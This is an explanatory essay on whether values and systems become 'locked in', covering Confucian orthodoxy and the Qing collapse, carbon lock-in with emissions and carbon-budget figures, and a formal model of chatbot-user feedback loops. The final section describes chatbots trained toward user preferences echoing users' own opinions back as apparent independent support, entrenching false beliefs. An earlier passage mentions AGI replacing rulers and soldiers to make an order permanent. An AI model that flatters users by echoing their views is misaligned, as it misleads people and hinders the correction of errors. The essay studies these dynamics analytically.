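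The Sui dynasty began to select some officials by written examination around AD 600, and under the Song (960–1279) examinations became the main route to high office. From 1315 the syllabus centred on the Four Books, a set of Confucian texts, as explained by the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200). Under the last two dynasties, the Ming (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1912), candidates had to pass local tests, then a provincial examination, then one in the capital.

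Boys began with a short rhyming primer that taught Confucian morals along with reading. Those who continued their studies memorised the Four Books and the older Five Classics, some 400,000 characters of text, and learned to write essays on them in a prescribed form. Their families paid for this because a degree brought legal privileges, local standing and perhaps an official post. The examiners had been educated in the same system and rewarded what they had learned themselves.

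Most candidates failed, and many of those who did became schoolteachers and taught the same books to the next set of boys. An emperor could die or a minister could fall from favour without much effect on what ambitious families taught their sons. Graduates also had good reason to defend the syllabus, since their rank depended on its prestige.

The content of the orthodoxy changed over time. Han scholars, Tang scholars and Zhu Xi's followers disagreed about which versions of the classics to trust and how to read them. Whether the doctrine held constant for two thousand years therefore depends on how much variation one allows. One has to allow a lot for the whole period, but much less for the six centuries after 1315.

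### Historians' doubts

Historians question almost every stage of the early story. MacAskill acknowledges in his notes that the "Hundred Schools" were far fewer than a hundred and overlapped heavily, and that perhaps only the Mohists and the Confucians were organised schools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy in Han Dynasty China*, labels such as "Confucianism" and "Daoism" owe much to later writers who sorted earlier texts into groups.

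Neininger's *Burying the Scholars Alive* argues that the most famous crime of the Qin, the burial alive of some 460 Confucian scholars in 212 BC, never happened. Two early Han writers had every reason to mention the burial, but neither did. Lu Jia, who had lived under the Qin, listed the First Emperor's misdeeds for the first Han emperor but left out both the burial and the book burning. A generation later, Jia Yi condemned the burning, but instead of praising any martyrs he made excuses for scholars who had been too frightened to protest. Neininger concludes that the burning was real and that Confucians invented the burial later, when they needed a shared story to unite them. In his notes, MacAskill accepts that the Qin executed scholars, but not that it buried them alive.

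The burning may also have done less damage than in the traditional account. The historian Michael Nylan points out that the Qin court employed specialists in the classics it supposedly destroyed, and Martin Kern notes that writers of the period kept quoting these texts. Eno (2010), in *The Fortunes of Confucianism During the Early Han*, adds that Confucians stayed at the Qin court, although in a weak position. The episode is poor evidence about whether a state can wipe out a doctrine by force, because the Qin probably never tried to do so completely and did not last long enough to finish.

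A larger dispute concerns the "victory" of Confucianism under the Han. The older account credits Emperor Wu (reigned 141–87 BC), who founded an academy for the study of the classics and, according to the historian Ban Gu, "abolished the hundred schools". Liang Cai rejects this account in *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014). Cai counted only six Confucians among the leading officials of Wu's reign of more than fifty years, but twelve in the twenty-five-year reign of Emperor Xuan (74–48 BC). According to Vankeerberghen's review of the book, Cai attributes the change to a scandal of 91 BC, in which the heir to the throne was accused of black magic. The purge that followed destroyed the hereditary groups that had almost monopolised high office, and classically trained scholars took their place.

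Van Ess (2015), reviewing Cai's *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire*, accepts that many Confucians gained office after the witchcraft scandal but thinks Emperor Wu may have laid the foundation for their rise earlier. Van Ess also objects that Cai relies on Ban Gu's history to show that Ban Gu was wrong. Chinese scholars have similarly argued over the slogan for Wu's policy, "dismiss the hundred schools of thought and revere only the Confucian arts". Ding (2020), in *The Debate Surrounding “Dismiss the Hundred Schools of Thought”*, argues that recent attempts to overturn the traditional account all misread the phrase in the same way.

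MacAskill's book already follows Cai, so it takes these doubts into account. If Cai is right, they strengthen one part of the argument. MacAskill wants to show that the dominant values could easily have been different, and a doctrine that got its chance through a witchcraft trial fits that description better than one an emperor adopted on its merits. But an empire of that size needed literate officials and would probably have trained them on some shared body of texts, so the scandal may explain why those texts were Confucian but not why there was an orthodoxy at all.

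Doubts about when Confucian orthodoxy began weaken the claim about how long it lasted. In *‘Confucian’ values and practices in Han China*, the historian Michael Loewe questions whether the Han was a Confucian empire in the later sense. He finds that few specialists in Confucian teaching reached high office in the first half of the dynasty, and he doubts how far knowledge of approved texts affected entry to official service even in the second half. He sees a cohesive system only from the Tang dynasty (618–907) onwards, when rulers had reason to counter Buddhism. *Opposition to Buddhism and the Han Legacy* reaches the compatible conclusion that sixth-century opponents of Buddhism shared values such as respect for parents but lacked the Buddhists' sense of being a group.

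According to a retelling of MacAskill's case on the EA Forum, every dynasty after the Qin embraced Confucianism, until 1912. Based on Loewe's evidence, the firmly established version lasted about 1,300 years at most, and Zhu Xi's syllabus lasted 590. Those are still very long periods, but the orthodoxy took most of a thousand years after the Hundred Schools to become firmly established, and it required an institution that nobody had originally designed for that purpose.

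### Four sources of instability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask in *AGI and Lock-in* why past governments have failed to last, and list four causes that can overlap:

- **Foreign intervention.** The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier.
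- **Ageing and death.** A new leader may not share the old one's views. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect, since the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.
- **Technological or social change that favours new values.** Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism.
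- **Internal rebellion.** Either the army and other essential supporters turn against the government or stand aside, or rebels win in spite of them.

All four affected China long before the nineteenth century, and they brought down dynasties without ending the orthodoxy. The Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279 and at first held no examinations, but restored them in 1315. The Manchus, who ruled as the Qing dynasty, took Beijing in 1644 and were holding examinations within two years. Both conquerors needed Chinese officials and the cooperation of local elites, and the examinations helped them get both. Rebels had the same need, and the founder of the Ming dynasty, who was born a peasant and came to power through rebellion, also restored the examinations.

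Succession could even strengthen the orthodoxy. Van Ess (2022), in *Ban Gu's View on the “Second Victory” of “Confucianism”*, retells a conversation in which the future Emperor Yuan urged his father, Emperor Xuan, to employ classical scholars. Xuan answered angrily that such men did not understand their own times, and predicted that his heir would bring chaos to the dynasty. When Yuan came to the throne in 48 BC, knowledge of the classics became, for the first time, the main qualification for the highest posts. Printing also helped to spread the approved teaching, a different effect from the one it had in Europe, because cheap woodblock editions put the classics and examination guides within reach of more families.

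*AGI and Lock-in* discusses governments, but the Chinese case shows that a doctrine can long outlast the governments that adopt it. The four causes threatened the orthodoxy only when they produced a ruler who saw no need for Confucian officials, or a rival kind of education that offered ambitious families better prospects.

### The late Qing and the rate definition

Both conditions were met in the nineteenth century, though decline was not continuous. According to a review in the *Journal of Chinese Studies* of Wensheng Wang's *White Lotus Rebels and South China Pirates* (2014), historians long judged the reign of the Jiaqing emperor (1796–1820) by what came later and treated it as the point where Qing power began to fail. More recent historians give the period's reforms more credit, arguing that officials rebuilt regions damaged by revolt and clearly eased the problems that people at the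 time complained of, even if they could not save the dynasty in the long run.

The rate definition requires a choice of how to measure harm. This section counts the losses that mattered to the Qing state itself: lives, territory, revenue and control over its provinces. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–1842). The Taiping war (1850–1864) was far more destructive, with a death toll usually put at 20 million or more. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the examinations and came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. The Taiping rebels burned Confucian books and held their own examinations on Christian texts. Britain and France occupied Beijing in 1860, before the Taiping war ended.

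The government defeated the Taiping by letting provincial officials raise their own armies and pay for them with a new tax on trade. The correction succeeded, since the dynasty survived for almost another fifty years. But it also moved soldiers and money out of the central government's control, which left that government less able to repair other kinds of damage.

In the Self-Strengthening movement, from about 1861 to 1895, officials built arsenals, shipyards and language schools but left the Confucian order largely alone. By the 1870s some of them were proposing that the examinations test science and mathematics, but the court made only small concessions. Agreeing on a remedy was difficult because hundreds of thousands of men held degrees or were studying for them, and a new syllabus would have made much of their learning worthless. This is a good example of what Homer-Dixon calls "social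 friction".

Japan then defeated China in 1894–1895, took Taiwan and demanded an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver, more than twice the central government's yearly revenue. The court had to borrow abroad to pay it. The defeat therefore made reform more urgent and harder to afford. On 11 June 1898 the Guangxu emperor began the Hundred Days' Reform, a series of edicts on schools, the army, the bureaucracy and the examinations. On 21 September his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, took control. She confined the emperor, had six reformers executed and cancelled most of the edicts.

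Two years later the court backed the anti-foreign Boxer uprising, and foreign armies occupied Beijing again. The peace terms of 1901 required China to pay a further 450 million taels. Cixi now approved many of the changes she had stopped in 1898, and more. The government reorganised the army, sent students abroad, abolished the examinations in September 1905 and promised a constitution.

The reforms came faster than any before them, but they helped bring down the dynasty. Abolishing the examinations broke the main tie between the court and educated families in the provinces. Chinese students in Japan read revolutionary newspapers. Cixi and the emperor died within a day of each other in November 1908, leaving the throne to a two-year-old. In October 1911 soldiers of the reorganised army mutinied at Wuchang, province after province declared independence, and the last emperor abdicated on 12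 February 1912. The revolutionaries succeeded because many in the groups that had defended the government against the Taiping had changed sides.

On this account, conditions worsened faster than the Qing could correct them, and the dynasty never caught up. The case appears to meet the rate definition at some time between 1895 and 1911, but the orthodoxy stopped meeting the constancy definition in those same years. The decline had become fixed, and it destroyed both the doctrine and the dynasty. Correcting problems too slowly can therefore end an order as well as fix one in place. Which of these happens depends partly on whether the damage falls on the people who keep the order running, since damage that fell only on the powerless could have gone on much longer.

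The verdict also depends on whose capacity for correction is measured. The Qing government could no longer repair the harm, but the people of China could replace the government, which was itself a kind of correction. It was a damaging one, since the republic soon broke up into territories under rival generals. The model in the previous section takes a society's institutions as given, so it has no way to represent the difference between a state that fails and a society that discards its state. It also leaves out reforms that create new opponents while they repair old damage.

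Most of the evidence that the Qing could not have recovered is that it did not. Cixi's change of course after 1900 shows that the court could agree to sweeping reform within a few years. If it had done so in 1898, or if an adult emperor had succeeded in 1908, the dynasty might have survived as a constitutional monarchy. Japan faced similar foreign pressure after an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its reformers remade the state within a generation, though they overthrew the shogun's government to do it. The Qing case fits the rate definition, but bad timing and bad luck explain the dynasty's fall nearly as well.

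### What a long but finite case can show

A sceptic about lock-in can accept Confucian orthodoxy in China as the strongest example of it and still point out that the orthodoxy ended. It had the support of a powerful state, a monopoly on the most attractive careers and an efficient way of training each generation, yet a few decades of outside pressure were enough to end it. The example is also a biased one, because people remember the orthodoxy for having lasted. A fair sample would include the Qin attempt to impose Legalism and the many other official doctrines that disappeared with their first patrons.

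Simple extrapolation supports the sceptic. The longest estimate of how long the orthodoxy lasted, two thousand years, suggests that such an order has about a one in two thousand chance of ending each year. If that chance stayed constant, the order would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and effectively no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of reaching a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 700 times lower. One case cannot establish the true rate, but no plausible reading of Chinese history suggests one nearly that low.

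The longtermist argument does not require the rate to stay constant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability is weak evidence about the future because each of its four causes could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, technology may one day stop producing major surprises, and AGI might replace mortal rulers and disloyal soldiers. China's history gives this argument some support. The examinations were a simple institution by modern standards, but they greatly reduced the effect of succession on doctrine and gave even conquerors and rebels a reason to keep the doctrine. The Confucian order fell when foreign intervention and new technology arrived together from societies that had developed outside its control.

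The two answers are partly compatible. China shows that a doctrine can outlast many governments when an institution trains successors in it, but this training was not enough to make the doctrine permanent. The case ended in 1905, so it provides little evidence about whether future technology could remove the remaining causes of change.

Even if Confucianism remains influential in China, it is far from locked in. Chinese people can now reject Confucius without giving up a career, which few educated men could do in 1800. Some people would still deny that the orthodoxy ended. The communist government suppressed Confucianism after 1949, but officials and scholars have since revived it. Ash (2026), in *Ancient Chinese Politics with Daniel Bell*, reports the philosopher's argument that Legalists and Confucians still "run the show" in China. MacAskill cites the World Values Survey, in which countries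 with a Confucian heritage form a distinct group, but in his notes he calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. He also dropped a discussion of studies that trace present attitudes to distant historical causes, after a review he had commissioned left him unconvinced by their methods.

The connectedness of the modern world is another reason to be cautious about comparing the two periods. Prospect's review of MacAskill's book notes that Rome and Han China lived almost independently of each other, whereas people today can influence the rest of civilisation. Separation limited how far any one orthodoxy could spread and let alternatives survive elsewhere. The reformers of 1898 could study Japan's recent changes and argue that China should copy them. Under a single world order, people who suspected their institutions were failing would have no independent society to compare them with.

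## Fossil-fuel infrastructure and climate change

Nobody measured how fast the Qing state's problems grew or how fast its officials solved them, so historians have to judge both from wars, debts and reforms. Climate change is far better documented, because scientists estimate every year how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) people emit, how much of it the land and oceans absorb, and how much the planet has warmed. Even with these figures, whether the world is falling behind depends on what counts as correction.

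### Carbon lock-in

Climate researchers have their own, older use of the word lock-in. Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" in a 1999 doctoral thesis at Tufts University and developed it in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000). He argued that industrial economies were slow to adopt technologies that would cut emissions, even when these seemed to pay for themselves, because fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had evolved together and now sustained one another.

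Petrol cars are an example of lock-in. As more people drive, more filling stations open and builders lay out more suburbs for drivers, which makes a car more useful to own. Carmakers and oil companies gain money, employees and political influence. Governments build roads, write rules with petrol engines in mind and come to rely on fuel taxes, while families choose homes and jobs that they can reach only by car. A company selling a better kind of vehicle has to compete with this whole arrangement. Economists say a system has increasing returns to scale when it becomes cheaper or more useful as it grows. This effect is one of the main causes of path dependence.

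*Synergistic impacts of low-carbon city pilot policy and information consumption pilot policy*, a study of Chinese policies, divides carbon lock-in into technological, institutional and social parts, and notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Some compare emissions with the carbon that natural sinks absorb. This resembles the comparison in the rate definition, although a society only partly controls natural sinks.

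Carbon lock-in is much weaker than what most longtermists mean by "lock-in". It lasts for decades, and Unruh, who coined the term, later wrote about how to escape it. It matters here because it slows correction while emissions continue.

### Committed emissions

Committed emissions are the emissions that existing equipment will produce if its owners run it as usual for its normal lifetime. If a coal plant normally lasts 40 years, one that opened in 2020 has committed emissions until 2060. Dan Tong of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues made the best-known count in 2019, covering the power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings in existence at the end of 2018. According to Envirotec's *Committed fossil fuel emissions could jeopardize international climate goals* (2019), they assumed lifetimes of about 40 years for power plants and industrial boilers and 15 years for cars.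 The total was 658 gigatonnes (Gt, billion tonnes) of CO₂, more than half of it from electricity. Carne reports in *We're already committed to too many emissions* that the power plants then planned or under construction would raise the total to 846 Gt.

Counting the fuel instead of the equipment that burns it gives a larger figure. bne IntelliNews' *Fossil fuel closures needed to stand any chance of meeting 1.5°C target* describes a later study of more than 25,000 oil and gas fields, along with coal mines in nine countries. If companies emptied every field and mine they had already developed, the fuel would produce 936 Gt. This figure cannot be added to Tong's because power plants burn fuel from the same mines and fields.

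Researchers judge the size of these amounts by comparing them with the remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO₂ that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, puts the remaining budget at 150 Gt for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 510 Gt for 1.7°C and 1,035 Gt for 2°C. Tong's 658 Gt is more than four times the 1.5°C budget and nearly two-thirds of the 2°C budget. The comparison is rough because, since 2018, owners have emitted part of that 658 Gt and built more plants, which commit them to further emissions.

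Committed emissions are also a forecast of what owners will do, and owners could act differently. Tong's total ranged from 226 to 1,479 Gt, depending on the assumptions about lifetimes and use. The team concluded that how far warming exceeds the Paris targets depends largely on equipment that nobody has built yet.

### The measured rates

The Global Carbon Project, the international team that compiles the standard yearly accounts of CO₂ emissions, projects in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that total emissions will reach 43.3 Gt of CO₂ in 2026, up from 42.8 Gt in 2025. Fossil fuels and cement account for 38.2 Gt, and changes in land use, such as clearing forest, for the other 5.1 Gt. Total emissions have grown by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before.

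Warming depends mainly on the running total of CO₂, so slower growth in emissions does not stop it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C above 1850–1900 levels, rising by 0.27°C a decade (range 0.2 to 0.4). Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimate that five more years of CO₂ at current levels, about 200 Gt, would add roughly 0.1°C to peak warming. At that ratio, emissions of 43.3 Gt a year add about 0.22°C a decade, which is most of the measured rate. Other greenhouse gases also contribute, as does cleaner air, because some pollution reflects sunlight and cools the planet.

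Land and oceans absorb about half of the CO₂ that people emit. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 the oceans absorbed the equivalent of 11.7 Gt of CO₂, the land absorbed 13.2 Gt and 16.1 Gt stayed in the air. The three do not quite add up to total emissions because scientists estimate each one separately. The amount left in the air was far higher in 2024, at about 29 Gt, because El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had brought heat and drought that weakened absorption on land. Emissions barely changed between the two years, so comparing only those years could give the false impression that the problem had almost halved.

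Forests and oceans slow the rate of worsening by absorbing CO₂, but warming appears to be making them less effective. Their absorption is not part of corrective capacity, because it would happen even if nobody had discovered climate change. Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) reports the Global Carbon Project's estimate that climate change, by weakening these sinks, has caused 8 per cent of the rise in atmospheric CO₂ since 1960. The Global Carbon Project (2025) also reports that warming and deforestation together have turned the tropical forests of Southeast Asia and large parts of South America from sinks into sources of CO₂.

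This resembles the erosion in the earlier stock-and-flow model, except that here damage speeds up the worsening instead of hampering the repair. The effect is modest so far. *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* (2026) estimates that a growing share of emissions stays in the air. As an order of magnitude, it estimates that this could shrink the remaining budget by 23 to 48 Gt, at most about a year of fossil emissions. Yearly swings also make the trend hard to see. For example, the land absorbed a record amount of carbon in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

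### Cutting emissions, removing carbon and adapting

If correction means cutting emissions, the harm to measure is the growth in yearly emissions. CSIRO reports that the expansion of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 Gt of emissions in 2026, or two-thirds of what rising energy demand would otherwise add. This implies that demand alone would add about 0.75 Gt a year. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) reports a projection that clean technology would offset between 64 and 79 per cent of the increase from rising demand by 2028, even if countries installed it faster.

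This reading understates the problem by implying that correction is only slightly too slow. Even if clean technology offset all the growth in demand, emissions would stay at about 43 Gt a year and the world would keep warming by more than 0.2°C a decade. Stopping the warming requires emissions to fall almost to zero, and lowering the temperature again requires removing CO₂ from the air.

If only removal counts, most of it comes from planting and regrowing forests. The Global Carbon Project estimates that this removed about 1.9 Gt of CO₂ a year over the past decade, around half of the 3.8 Gt a year released by permanent deforestation. The total of 43.3 Gt already includes this deduction; without it, emissions were about 45 Gt. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO₂ from the air, remove less in a year than the roughly 2 million tonnes that fossil fuels emit in thirty minutes.

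UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C this century would require removing about 320 Gt of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and storing it permanently. That averages more than 4 Gt a year until 2100. Newer removal methods alone would take roughly 150,000 years at their present rate. UNEP considers it uncertain whether removal on this scale is achievable.

Adaptation, such as sea walls, drought-resistant crops, storm warnings and air conditioning, reduces the harm that warming does to people but leaves the CO₂ in the atmosphere. If warming continues at 0.27°C a decade, it will rise from 1.37°C to 1.64°C by 2035, an increase of about 20 per cent. To keep total harm steady over that decade, adaptation would have to cut the harm done at any given level of warming by about 16 per cent if harm grows in proportion to warming, or by about 30 per cent if it grows with the square of warming.

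There is no agreed global measure of harm per degree of warming, so nobody can say whether adaptation is keeping up. Even monetary estimates of harm change greatly. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a review of recent science, according to which the economic damage from carbon emissions may be up to four times earlier estimates. Adaptation can also add to warming. CSIRO notes that record summer heat in Western Europe in 2026 increased demand for cooling, which raises emissions wherever fossil fuels supply the electricity.

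| What counts as correction | Rate of worsening | Rate of correction | Correction as a share of worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding growth in emissions | About 0.75 Gt more each year from rising demand | About 0.5 Gt a year | About two-thirds |
| Removing CO₂, including by forests | About 45 Gt a year emitted | About 1.9 Gt a year | About 4 per cent |
| Removing CO₂ by newer methods only | About 45 Gt a year emitted | About 0.002 Gt a year | About 0.005 per cent |
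| Adapting | About 20 per cent more warming in a decade | Unknown; 16 per cent less harm per degree would keep pace if harm is proportional to warming | Unknown |

Wherever figures exist for both, correction is slower than worsening. But the rate definition also requires that society be unable to make correction the faster of the two again, and it could do that by emitting less. Emissions would have to fall by about 96 per cent to match the amount people now remove, which would be very hard but not obviously impossible. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026) reports that clean electricity is rapidly replacing the sources of about 60 per cent of global emissions, mostly power stations and road vehicles, at little or no extra cost. The other 40 per cent comes from aviation, shipping, heavy industry and agriculture, where the alternatives cost more or are at an early stage. If only the first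 60 per cent were eliminated, roughly 18 Gt a year would remain, more than nine times what people now remove.

Governments have not pledged to cut emissions fast enough. UNEP's path with the smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C requires greenhouse gas emissions to be 45 per cent lower in 2035 than in 2025. If countries kept their pledges in full, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent, between a quarter and a third of the required cut. The shortfall reflects both a lack of capacity to cut emissions faster and a failure to use the capacity that exists, but these figures alone do not show how much each contributes.

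### Social and physical irreversibility

Some of the consequences of burning fossil fuels are irreversible only for social reasons. A government can close a coal plant before its fortieth year, revoke a drilling licence or tax petrol. Tong's team suggested starting with electricity and industry, which produced 75 per cent of the committed emissions but accounted for less than 25 per cent of the equipment's economic value. Such measures are difficult because owners want compensation, workers would lose their jobs and voters dislike higher bills. According to the study of oil fields and mines, each new project adds to these legal and political barriers, a form of what Homer-Dixon called social friction.

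Policy can also keep plants running longer. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) says that the Trump administration has ordered coal plants to stay open beyond their planned closing dates. Such orders increase committed emissions without any new construction, just as early closures would reduce them.

Physical irreversibility is different because no law can restore an ice sheet within the lifetime of anyone now alive. According to the review described by Down To Earth, the world's glaciers could lose up to 39 per cent of their mass even without further warming, which would eventually raise the sea by about 113 millimetres. Heat takes about 25 years to pass from the ocean's surface to a depth of 2,000 metres, so part of the warming from today's energy imbalance has yet to appear. UNEP warns that the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean currents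 and coral reefs grows with each year above 1.5°C. Removing CO₂ could bring the temperature back down by 2100, but the lost ice would not return when the temperature fell.

Governments that delay closing fossil-fuel power stations can still close them later, but they cannot undo the sea-level rise the delay has added. If countries continue their current policies until 2050, the emissions up to that date will commit the world to 300 millimetres of further sea-level rise by 2300. If they continue until 2090, the commitment grows to 800 millimetres, about 600 of which strict policies could have prevented.

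Carbon lock-in fails Ord's test for lock-in because enough governments could decide to end it, but the loss of an ice sheet meets the test. Under the rate definition, whether the world is locked in depends on how harm is measured. Correction could still overtake the damage if the measure is CO₂ in the air. If the measure is sea level, correction may already be too slow to catch up for centuries, because the sea will keep rising after emissions stop and people can only defend the coast or move away from it.

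### Whether carbon lock-in is weakening

Solar power and lithium-ion batteries both cost roughly 90 per cent less than in 2010. Prices fell largely because manufacturers made more panels and batteries and learned to make them better, so the increasing returns that Unruh blamed for carbon lock-in now also favour the alternatives to fossil fuels. According to Scripps News, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as people expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, and solar power seven times as fast.

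The effect is clearest in electricity. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national policies, found that clean sources met all the growth in global power demand in 2025, according to Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, found that emissions from power stations fell by 0.9 per cent that year while total fossil emissions rose by 0.7 per cent. Electricity made up more than half of the committed emissions in Tong's estimate, so a weakening of lock-in would matter most there. But new solar farms that only meet extra demand leave old coal plants running, and committed emissions shrink only when owners close those plants or use them less.

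CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing richer, compared with 22 in the previous decade. The 40 produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. China, which produces 32 per cent, is not yet among them, but Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026* (2026) finds that its emissions have been level for more than two years, after peaking in March 2024. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout report says* (2025) notes that projected warming by 2100 has fallen from 4°C before the Paris Agreement to 2.6°C.

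The projected fall of 0.4 per cent in fossil emissions for 2026 is weaker evidence of a lasting decline than it looks. The true change could be between a fall of 1.5 per cent and a rise of 0.6 per cent. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Budget, told We Demain that about half the fall was due to the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil expensive. Fossil emissions also fell by 3.3 per cent when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis of 2009 and 5.7 per cent in the 2020 pandemic, and each time they later rose to new highs. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré predicts another rebound once the oil crisis ends, in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

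People are still extending the fossil-fuel system. Coal emissions will rise by 0.6 per cent in 2026, and India's fossil emissions by 4.4 per cent. Mongabay reports that banks increased their funding for fossil-fuel projects by more than 20 per cent in 2024, to $162.5 billion. In the United States, according to Climate Solutions News, companies have cancelled 21 gigawatts of clean energy since January 2025, and additions of fossil capacity rose by 71 per cent across 2025 and 2026, mainly because of data centres. Growth in renewables there slowed by only 2 per cent, so the change of policy has boosted fossil fuels more than it has slowed renewables.

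Experts read this evidence differently. Niklas Höhne, whose institute is a partner in Climate Action Tracker, thinks global emissions may be about to peak and then decline much faster than expected. Semafor's *Paris Agreement target off the table, report says* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 energy outlooks in which most forecasters expected a peak between 2030 and 2035. Glen Peters, a member of the Global Carbon Project's team, says present changes are "not sufficient to lock in a peak in global emissions". He uses "lock in" in a positive sense, to mean a decline that would continue regardless of oil prices or elections.

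On the evidence so far, carbon lock-in is weakening in electricity and cars, but much less in the rest of the economy. A peak in emissions would be hard to recognise even if it had already happened. Friedlingstein says it would take five years of data to confirm one in China alone. At present rates, the world emits more than 200 Gt of CO2 in five years, which is more than the remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

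## Beliefs reinforced by chatbots

Climate scientists can check their estimates against thermometer and satellite readings, which do not depend on what anyone believes. Many errors cannot be checked this way and come to light only because some people keep disagreeing openly with the majority. A technology that spread mistaken beliefs while making people's views more alike could therefore cause harm and make that harm more difficult to correct.

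In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a feedback loop between AI chatbots and their users may eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from text that people have written and from the answers that people prefer. The chatbots repeat what the models have learned, and some of their many users adopt it. Developers then train new models on what these users write and prefer, and the cycle repeats. With each cycle, a belief can gain support even though nobody has found new evidence for it.

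Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. This is broader than value lock-in because it includes factual errors, such as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. In their formal model, they define it more strictly, as a belief becoming irreversibly entrenched.

### Double counting

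In the formal model, *N* agents try to estimate an unknown number, μ. In each round, every agent measures μ once, with a random error of typical size σ. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements. The precision of that belief, which measures how confident the agent is entitled to be, is *t*/σ² after *t* rounds, so it grows linearly.

Each agent also has a combined belief, which averages its private belief with the combined beliefs other agents report, giving more weight to more precise beliefs. Trust determines how much a report counts. At a trust of 0, an agent ignores the report; at 0.5, it treats the reported belief as half as precise as stated; and at 1, it takes the stated precision at face value. Trust can also exceed 1.

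To represent a chatbot, Qiu and colleagues make one agent the AI and the other *N* − 1 its users, who do not communicate with each other. The AI's trust in each user, λ₁, stands for how strongly training fits it to people's preferences. Each user's trust in the AI is λ₂. If *a* is the precision of the AI's combined belief and *u* that of each user's, they change from one round to the next as follows:

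*a*(*t* + 1) = (*t* + 1)/σ² + (*N* − 1)λ₁*u*(*t*)

*u*(*t* + 1) = (*t* + 1)/σ² + λ₂*a*(*t*)

The fraction in each equation represents evidence from the agent's own measurements, and the rest is confidence borrowed from others. The mistake is to treat borrowed confidence as independent evidence. Suppose a user tells the chatbot what they believe, and training makes the chatbot slightly more likely to give the same view. The user counts its answer as independent support, although it partly repeats their own opinion. The chatbot then learns from the user's increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

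Each circuit from users to AI and back multiplies borrowed confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the borrowed confidence fades and everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while the evidence from measurements grows only linearly, so new evidence has less and less influence. The probability that the group ends up at exactly the true value is then zero. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1. In simulations, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9 but settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

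The theorem as printed refers to private beliefs, but the proof is about combined beliefs. Private beliefs converge on the truth in every case, so a user who ignored the chatbot would eventually get the right answer.

### How large and how lasting the error is

In this theorem, a belief is "false" unless it is exactly right, and the equations imply that the error can be very small. With 100 users, a product of 1.1 and equal trust in both directions, the group typically ends up wrong by only about 2 per cent of σ. A measurement in the hundredth round has less than 1 per cent of the influence of one in the first, but by then the group has averaged thousands of others. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, measurements after the first two rounds have almost no influence, and each agent's typical error alternates between about 10 and 33 per cent of σ from one round to the next. The error reaches 33 per cent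 because all 100 users give the AI's single first measurement a weight of one third and then pass it back to the AI.

In the model, the users' own measurement errors are independent, so they mostly cancel out and do little harm. If everyone had begun with the same mistake, perhaps from relying on the same flawed study, averaging would not remove it and the loop would preserve it.

Taken literally, the formula makes lock-in almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues reject this reading because people discount the opinions of large groups. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If λ₁ shrank as the number of users grew, so that (*N* − 1)λ₁ stayed at 1, the condition for lock-in would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either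 kind of trust for real chatbots, so their paper cannot show which side of the threshold people are on.

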